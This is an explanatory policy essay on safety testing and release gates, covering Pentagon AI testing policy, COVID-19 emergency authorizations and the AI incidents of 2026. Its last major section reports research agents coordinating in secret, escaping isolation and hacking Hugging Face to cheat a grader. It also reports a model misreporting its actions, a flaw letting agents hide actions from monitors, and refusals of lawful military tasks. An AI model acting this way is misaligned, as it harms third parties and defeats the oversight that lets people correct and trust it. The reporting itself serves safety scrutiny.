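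In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. The update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum also makes assurance part of the contract, so an AI system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement is closer to a test for loss of control than anything in the federal review of frontier models, though that depends on how the military measures "controllable".

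### A board for removing barriers

Five months earlier, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department to eliminate "blockers", including "test and evaluation and certification" and obstacles to sharing data and hiring staff. The instruction appeared in the AI strategy issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He also told officials to approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war".

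The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, so on a literal reading the board might be able to waive its review. However, the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary, and the strategy doesn't mention the directive, so whether the board has this power is open to legal argument.

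The board can act without an emergency. Hegseth's instruction relies on wartime reasoning but doesn't require a war, so no peace treaty or expiry date would end it. Each of the board's decisions would be a waiver, and years of monthly waivers could add up to erosion, though erosion that is better documented than most.

Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. If Larch were one of those models, its full 30-day test would take up all of that time unless testers got access before release. Hegseth's justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which could refer to the goals of AI systems or to agreement among his own offices.

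There is a reasonable case for hurrying, since soldiers can die while one office repeats a test that another has already done. In a speech that month, reported by Air University, Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks. But a weapon that doesn't work is also an operational risk, and a Barrier Removal Board would have cleared the Mark 14 very quickly despite its defects.

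A later memo on defences against drones handles the problem better. Hegseth signed it on September 28, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its terms. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something has changed that creates new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials give an interim or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. If an official doesn't answer a request within 30 days, it goes to Hegseth's office, whereas under Gottheimer's bill on frontier models it would be approved automatically.

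This approach keeps the test but shortens the process around it. It also favors granting requests, because an official who rejects one must sign an explanation. The burden of proof similarly shifted to the people who wanted to wait at Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch.

Congress has been more cautious about military AI than the Pentagon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the defence act for fiscal 2026 set up a steering committee of senior officials whose tasks include writing policy on evaluating AI. Lawfare warns that the Pentagon's willingness to take risks may make the act's assessment framework less focused on safety in practice than it looks on paper.

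### Half as many testers

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive tests that Congress has required by law. But Hegseth had already cut the number of people who oversee those tests.

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. It oversees how the armed services test major weapons in realistic conditions, so that builders are no longer the only judges of their own work, as they were at Newport. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), dated May 27, Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function not required by law. He cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support within a week. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

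The office had 89 authorised civilian posts before the memo, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Because programmes fell proportionally less than posts, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four.

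GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Staff said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Losing a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some live tests by developing weapons through a faster acquisition route.

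Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). No disaster has confirmed their warning so far, but a developing one would be hard to notice, because a test office that misses a fault issues the same clean report it would if there were no fault.

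The cuts don't abolish the legal requirement to test, but they could make the testing less thorough. Hegseth justified them in 2025 on grounds of efficiency, without invoking an emergency. If testers approved a faulty weapon during a war, people might blame wartime pressure for a weakness in testing that predated the war, as they could with the Mark 14.

A Senate proposal would also give some of this work to the users, by creating a command for robots and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Lockwood's officers are a good argument for letting users test weapons, but Lockwood had no reason to defend the Mark 14. A command that exists to field autonomous systems might be reluctant to find that they don't work.

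### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best-known AI dispute of 2026 was over limits on use, not tests. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations the following February, it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted the right to any lawful use, which his January strategy had made standard in AI contracts. When the talks failed, he called Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department formalised the label in early March. Contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their military work. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive the label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

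The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes one of them, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, as focused on adversaries who might sabotage a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had used this law unlawfully. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

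The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. In the spring, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the label under this law while the case continued. It weighed a mainly financial harm to Anthropic against military procurement during an active conflict and decided the balance favoured the government.

On September 25, the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and within the contract. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the question was what the company does and "not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft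 Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic's two limits on Claude would have applied however long the Pentagon tested it, so the case isn't direct evidence about whether a war would suspend safety evaluations. It is indirectly relevant because one of Anthropic's reasons for its limit on weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough to choose targets without a person. When a developer uses a contract to rule out uses its system can't yet handle, the contract serves part of the purpose of a release gate. If a military customer can insist on any lawful use, that protection disappears and the customer's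 own testers have to replace it.

The Pentagon's position has some basis. A commander who relies on a system needs to know that it won't refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation, and according to the court record, Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents. Realistic tests could find such failures beforehand.

### Where the comparison breaks down

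Crews could see the Mark 14 fail even though its faults were hard to diagnose. Daspit watched nine torpedoes reach a stationary ship without exploding. A misaligned system, by contrast, may appear to work well for as long as that serves its goals. Larch would keep the substations running and its users happy while it disabled its own monitoring, so users would have no visible failure to report.

The torpedo also behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. The firing pin that jammed against Japanese hulls jammed when warheads were dropped from a crane in Hawaii, because the speed and angle of impact were the same. Lockwood's officers could therefore learn from ten dropped warheads how the torpedo would perform in combat. If an AI system can tell when it is being tested, ten successful tests might show only that it behaves safely during tests.

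The Navy's mistakes were also reversible in a way that a loss of control is not. A dud could reveal a submarine's position and get its crew killed, but it couldn't copy itself or interfere with the workshop making the new firing pins. The Navy had 21 months to find three faults, and the torpedoes were no harder to repair at the end than at the start.

The Mark 14 is therefore a better guide to ordinary unreliability in military AI, such as a system that misreads targets in an unfamiliar climate, than to a system like Agent-4. Users in the field may well discover ordinary unreliability, but to discover a problem like Agent-4's, they would need to examine the system's internal workings or build tests that it can't distinguish from real use.

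## Emergency approvals and unvetted algorithms during COVID-19

Unlike the Mark 14, new medical products in the United States face an effective test that an emergency can suspend. A company normally can't sell a new drug, vaccine or diagnostic test until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or cleared it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA relaxed this requirement openly and on recorded dates. For one class of products it nearly dropped the requirement altogether, and soon regretted it. In the same months, hospitals and England's exam regulator relied on algorithms that had never had to meet such a requirement.

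### How emergency authorization works

Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA permit unapproved medical products, or new uses of approved ones, during an emergency. The health secretary must first determine that an emergency could significantly affect national security or the health and security of Americans, and then declare that it justifies emergency authorizations for a type of product. FDA then decides on each product separately. The secretary took both steps for COVID-19 tests on February 4, 2020.

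The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) lists four criteria for emergency authorization. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, there must be no adequate approved alternative, and it must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. Medical devices normally have to meet a much higher standard, "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". According to GAO's *COVID-19 FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a manufacturer's emergency application for a test is 100 or 200 pages long, compared with about 2,000 for full approval.

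FDA attaches conditions to each authorization. Developers of COVID-19 tests had to give doctors fact sheets on how to interpret results, collect data on how well the test worked, and report suspected false results. The agency can revoke an authorization if the product no longer meets the criteria. Every authorization lapses when the secretary's declaration ends, although patients already taking a product may continue if their doctor thinks it necessary, according to FDA's *FAQs*. The declaration can outlast the public health emergency, so the end of a crisis doesn't automatically restore the normal standard.

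An emergency authorization is therefore a waiver, like one under Article 46 of the EU's AI Act, and it still requires a test, though a weaker one.

### Antibody tests

In February 2020, the main problem with emergency authorization was that it let too few tests through. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the only authorized test, and many laboratories found that it didn't work. No other test was available outside CDC until February 29. That day, FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start using tests they had developed and checked themselves, as long as they applied for authorization within 15 business days.

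On March 16, FDA went further for antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood. A company could sell one without applying to FDA, as long as it did its own checks of the test, notified the agency and included certain information with the product. According to Shah and Shuren's *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, mistakes seemed less dangerous because antibody tests aren't meant to diagnose a current infection, and researchers urgently needed to know how far the virus had spread. FDA also wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests.

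The March policy was closer to a suspension than a waiver, because FDA set aside the authorization requirement for a whole class of tests without examining any of them first. It did this through "enforcement discretion", announcing that it would not object to unauthorized tests.

The number of commercial antibody tests rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April, according to MD+DI. By May 4, FDA had authorized only 12. Many of the others performed badly, and some companies falsely claimed that FDA had approved their test or that it could diagnose an infection. According to a later article by two FDA officials, reported by MedTech Dive, government officials made the problem worse by promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

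Even a good antibody test could mislead people who used it to decide whether they were safe to return to work. Suppose 5% of people have had the virus, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it will produce 45 true positives and about 48 false ones. Researchers can correct for this when they estimate how far the virus has spread, but a person who tests positive can't tell whether their result is correct.

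House Democrats complained in a staff memo that FDA wasn't doing enough to police the tests, according to Good Morning America. In April, the agency arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test the kits. An FDA official told the HHS Office of Inspector General that, as far as the agency knew, the government had never before formally tested products of this kind and used the results to regulate them. By early 2021, FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

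FDA reversed the policy on May 4, seven weeks after announcing it, and gave commercial manufacturers 10 business days to apply for authorization or stop distributing their tests. Those that applied could keep selling while they waited, so FDA again required a review, but not before sale.

By November 2020, FDA had removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed to stay on the market, and GAO puts the eventual total at more than 260. Some of these tests may not have been bad, because FDA also removed tests whose makers hadn't applied in time. It sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign ones on an import inspection list, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*. In the article that MedTech Dive cites, FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel wrote that other factors may have contributed to the flood of tests, but "our March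 16 policy allowed it to happen".

The diagnostic tests that laboratories could use before review also had problems, though these attracted less attention. Seven laboratories used the February policy in its first week. One later withdrew its test because of contamination, and the tests from three others had design or validation problems. FDA later analysed 125 applications from laboratories and found design or validation problems in 82.

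FDA tolerated these tests for much longer. In September 2021, laboratories could still use 370 tests whose applications the agency hadn't reviewed. Officials told GAO that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of tests grew, but FDA didn't start to phase out the practice until November, more than 20 months after it began. It had no policy on when to start or stop using enforcement discretion in an emergency. FDA ended the antibody policy quickly because its failures were publicly embarrassing, but the exception for diagnostic tests drew less attention and had no expiry date.

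Most commercial makers of diagnostic tests chose to get authorization before selling, although another March 16 policy let them sell without waiting for it. The Inspector General isn't sure why, but one developer that started early said insurers wouldn't pay for its test until it had authorization. Authorization also brought some protection from lawsuits. If customers, insurers or lawyers care about a release gate, companies may go through it even when they could legally avoid it.

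### Hydroxychloroquine

FDA made a different mistake with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. On March 28, 2020, it authorized the drug for certain hospital patients who couldn't join a clinical trial. FDA later reversed the decision, and its memo explaining why describes the evidence it had in March (FDA, 2020). The drug had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China had found that a closely related drug helped, and a French study of 20 patients had found that hydroxychloroquine reduced the amount of virus, but neither had randomly assigned patients to treatment.

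Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned patients to hydroxychloroquine or usual care. In its preliminary results, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, so the trial didn't show that the drug increased deaths, but it ruled out any meaningful reduction in them. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency authorization on June 15, after 11 weeks. By then critics had accused the agency of putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020).

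The authorization required doctors to report each patient's outcome, but those reports contributed little to this discovery. By late May, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment, and the government had received reports on 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many of those courses had reached hospitals or patients, so the reporting rate is unclear. Even complete reports would have lacked a comparison group, whereas RECOVERY was a controlled trial already under way and could answer the question.

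### Prediction models in hospitals

Hospitals also needed to know which patients were likely to become dangerously ill. Epic, whose software stores patient records at many American hospitals, offered a Deterioration Index that recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Singh and colleagues' *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (2021), more than 100 hospitals had installed the index, and doctors used it widely for COVID-19 patients, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* notes that Epic hadn't developed it to predict breathing problems in these patients. Hospitals already had the software, so no one had to make an emergency decision to release it.

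Singh and colleagues compared the index's scores with the outcomes of 392 COVID-19 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. The index gave a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a high alarm threshold, 74% of the patients it flagged did deteriorate, but it flagged only 39% of all those who deteriorated. Doctors could reasonably treat an alarm as a warning, but it would have been dangerous to assume that patients who weren't flagged were safe.

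Later studies had mixed results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results from 542,983 hospital visits and also found 79%, almost exactly what Epic had reported. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients and found that the index performed acceptably when they judged each prediction separately but poorly when they judged a patient's whole stay. It also performed worse for some groups, including American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

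The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common deterioration is, just as the chance that a positive antibody test is correct depends on how common infection is. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, about 21% of COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of ordinary ward patients. Suppose an alarm catches half of the patients who will deteriorate and goes off wrongly for 9% of the others. About 20% of its alarms would be correct on the ordinary ward and about 60% on the COVID-19 ward. A hospital that used the same threshold for both could therefore misjudge how likely an alarm was to be correct, even if the index ranked patients equally well in each.

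Epic's index turned out to be moderately useful, but doctors began using it on COVID-19 patients before any published evidence showed whether it was useful.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ*, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, and updated it as new studies appeared. The first version, in April 2020, rated all 31 models it covered at high risk of bias, which means their reported accuracy was probably too optimistic. The last update, in 2022, assessed 606 models, or new tests of existing models, that predicted who would catch the disease or how patients would fare. It rated 545 of them (90%) at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common faults were too few patients and poor evaluation.

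Speed was only part of the explanation. The 4C Mortality Score, one of the models the reviewers considered promising, appeared in September 2020. Its developers used data on more than 35,000 British hospital patients, and they could work quickly because a research network was already collecting it.

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans had the worst record. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, found 2,212 papers from roughly the first nine months of 2020. After screening them for relevance and quality, they examined 62 in detail and concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Some developers had trained models on scans of adults with COVID-19 and scans of children aged one to five without it. Such a model can get a nearly perfect score by learning to tell adults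 from children. Its developers tested it, but the test data had the same flaw as the training data, so the test could not reveal the problem.

It is unclear how many doctors relied on these models, most of which may never have been used outside research. Weak evidence in a paper does less harm if hospitals must check the model before using it. But some hospitals used the Epic index without waiting for such a check.

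### England's exam algorithm

England's government cancelled school exams in March 2020, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have earned and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual expected these grades to be generous, and accepting them all would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to well over a third.

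Ofqual therefore used an algorithm that relied mainly on the rankings. For each subject at each school, it took the spread of grades from the previous three years, adjusted it for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams, and gave out those grades in rank order. Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students, and the adjusted spread includes 10% A*s, 20% As and 5% fails. The top two students get an A*, the next four get an A, and the student at the bottom fails, even if the teacher expected everyone to pass. A brilliant student at a school with no recent A* grades would struggle to get one.

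This method doesn't work for very small classes, so Ofqual mostly accepted teachers' grades in classes of about five or fewer and combined the two methods in classes of up to about 15. This was a reasonable technical fix, but it gave wealthier students more of the generous grades because small classes are more common in private schools. Private schools' share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which usually have larger classes.

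Ofqual had several warnings. In April, the Royal Statistical Society proposed that independent statisticians advise on the method, but it and Ofqual couldn't agree on confidentiality terms. In July, Parliament's Education Committee warned that the system could disadvantage some groups of students and asked Ofqual to publish the details immediately, but Ofqual waited until results day. Scotland had used a similar approach, and its government abandoned it on August 11 after a week of protests.

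England went ahead two days later. The algorithm lowered 39% of teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Students lost university places and protested in the streets. On August 17, four days after the results came out, Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, gave every student the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

The algorithm was probably fairer than its reputation in one respect, since it kept national results close to those of earlier years, as the government had asked. But many individual grades can be unfair even when the national averages are good. Like the torpedo station at Newport, Ofqual both designed the product and judged whether it was good enough, and outsiders couldn't examine it properly until students had their results.

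### How people found and reversed the errors

| Error | How people found it | Who could reverse it | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests sold without review | Bad tests on the market, then government laboratory tests | FDA | 7 weeks |
| Hydroxychloroquine authorization | A large randomized trial | FDA | 11 weeks |
| Hospitals' use of an unvalidated index | Researchers compared its scores with outcomes | Each hospital separately | No general reversal |
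| Flawed imaging models | Reviews of published papers | No single authority | None |
| Exam grades | Students opened their results | Ofqual and the education secretary | 4 days |

The exam algorithm was withdrawn fastest because the students it harmed all learned about the harm on the same morning and knew which minister to blame. Each student could also compare the algorithm's grade with the one a teacher had expected. A patient whom the Epic index failed to flag had no such comparison, and a doctor might never learn that the index should have raised an alarm.

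Hydroxychloroquine shows that harm can go unnoticed by the people it affects. No doctor could have told from a few dozen patients that the drug did nothing, but a trial showed it by following thousands of patients and including a comparison group. Similar trials could reveal hard-to-see faults in AI systems, provided that someone sets up the comparison before the system is in use everywhere. They would be less effective against a misaligned system that recognised the trial and behaved well during it.

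Someone also needs the authority to act on the result. The FDA could revoke an authorization by letter, but Wynants and colleagues could only publish their review and hope that hospitals read it.

It also matters whether the product can be withdrawn. Officials could replace a grade in a database, although universities had to find room for thousands of extra students. The FDA could stop sales of an antibody test, but it could not take back advice that people had already followed. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the White House gives a clear order to shut down Agent-4, but copies are already running in China.

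### The defence of speed

The antibody tests are weak evidence against emergency authorization, because FDA had let companies skip that process. FDA authorized 117 COVID-19 tests through it by the end of May 2020, compared with 17 in 12 months during the 2009 flu pandemic. To move this quickly, it accepted smaller studies and let developers use artificial samples, made by adding inactivated virus or other viral material to human specimens, because samples from real patients were scarce. This left FDA less certain about the tests, but once better material was available, it sent developers standard samples so that users could compare the tests.

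A slower review would also have harmed people. CDC's faulty test left the United States with almost no testing for most of February while the virus spread. The harm from delay, d in the formula for whether a test is worth its delay, was high and rising, so waiting for ordinary approval would have been hard to defend.

COVID-19 vaccines are the best argument for speed, because their developers saved time mainly outside the tests. They overlapped research stages that normally run in sequence and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. FDA reviewers examined data as it arrived. If a vaccine had failed, its makers and their government backers would have lost large sums and discarded the doses.

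Vaccines still went through large trials. About 43,000 people took part in the main trial of the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, and half of them received a placebo. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reported 8 cases of COVID-19 among vaccinated participants and 162 in the placebo group, counting from a week after the second dose. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants in such trials to have had two months of follow-up after their last dose, because most vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks. Recruiting more people could not shorten that wait. The agency authorized the vaccine on December 11, 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

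Even this trial was too small to reliably detect very rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one person in 50,000, a trial that vaccinates about 22,000 people has only a 36% chance of including at least one case. Doctors recognised a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated, and regulators then added warnings. Follow-up after release was necessary, but it supplemented a strong test.

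FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and the vaccine within nine months of each other, both under Section 564. It accepted two small, non-randomized reports for hydroxychloroquine but required a trial of tens of thousands of people for the vaccine. Section 564 requires only that it be reasonable to believe a product "may be effective", so how strict an emergency review was depended largely on what FDA's officials chose to require.

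## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to release requirements

During the pandemic, the FDA relaxed its reviews to get products that might fight the virus. In the AI incidents of 2026, agents that companies were still testing broke into other organisations' computers, so the products had caused the problem and nobody needed them to fix it. The companies mostly responded by stopping work and adding safeguards. As of early December, federal law required none of these steps.

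### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when the company was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On May 12, one agent left a note for the others on a shared server, and by the end of the month agents had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But the people who handled the first security incident, in early July, didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

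That incident began on July 4, when the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its hacking tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Most of the tasks they discussed there came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and they started looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

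Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, the day the agents gained control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. Most of them already had the correct answers, but they believed, wrongly, that the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI calls this misaligned behaviour, and it was, though it is a long way from Agent-4's plan to take control in *AI 2027*. Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that the attack was outside its instructions and paused, until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. (Brewster activates Skynet under much the same kind of pressure.)

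OpenAI's internal hacking tests had never had a gate, which is the first of the five ways a gate can fail, so there was no check for an emergency to remove. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that its August version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

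### Other breaches and a British test

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had incidents in 2026. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) also mentions agents that tried to hack into federal databases.

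Britain's AI Security Institute looked for this kind of behaviour in simulation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. The Next Web reported in September that, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

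In OpenAI's own test of whether models attack the surrounding security infrastructure, by contrast, Astra had done much better than Sol. Both results can be right, because the tasks and conditions differed. But a reviewer who saw only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether Astra was safer than its predecessor in every respect. The institute's findings came out on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to release Astra. They concerned a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known about them earlier.

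### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI first responded to the July attack by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was narrower, covering only the latest models intended for release. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

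OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early evidence that Astra had Critical hacking abilities as another reason for the pause, besides the attack. The company's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards for such models during development, so OpenAI might have slowed down that August even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face.

A new monitoring rule may matter more than the pause. Monitoring must now cover all training and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. After a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

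OpenAI's staff have to show that the warning signs are false, so inconclusive evidence now leads to a stop. This reverses the burden of proof that kept Agent-4 running, although the rule isn't a release gate because it applies to systems already running. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

On September 20, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitors alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff took far longer than the rule allows. The alert still came much sooner than in July, when agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI's monitoring raised one.

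OpenAI then stopped training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. It directed teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until October 23.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI decided for itself that its repairs were good enough. It told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings on October 22.

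### A model held back for its behaviour

On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model behind the September 20 incident. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

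This is the clearest case from 2026 of a company holding back a model because of how it behaved rather than what customers might do with it. The decision was also a sacrifice for OpenAI, which had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product. But the 2025 Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold for misalignment, so the standard for release was at least partly a matter of judgement. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if OpenAI lowered that standard for the next model.

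On October 29, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's edits to its Spec don't fix Agent-4 either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, which are more useful for catching a model like Agent-4.

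Anthropic also delayed its next training run and paused general releases that autumn, again by its own choice.

### The accord, the task force and the December deadlines

On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House accord. They promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies also said they would work to ensure that their systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), much as had happened in July.

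Trump called the standards "morally binding". The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and Trump announced the task force on October 4 without stating any role for it in enforcing the accord.

The task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report to the president, and its report isn't due until February 2027 at the earliest. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The charter also covers the potential consequences of excessive regulation.

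Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, said in October that the government wasn't "just going to sit around" while companies reported on themselves.

He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. For enforcement, he wants to rely on existing criminal and civil law. Legal experts doubt this will be easy because lawmakers didn't write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety*.

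On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment in critical areas. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of these commitments requires a company to delay a release or gives the auditor the power to block one.

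| Response | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Voluntary | Both over |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule | Voluntary | Company policy since August |
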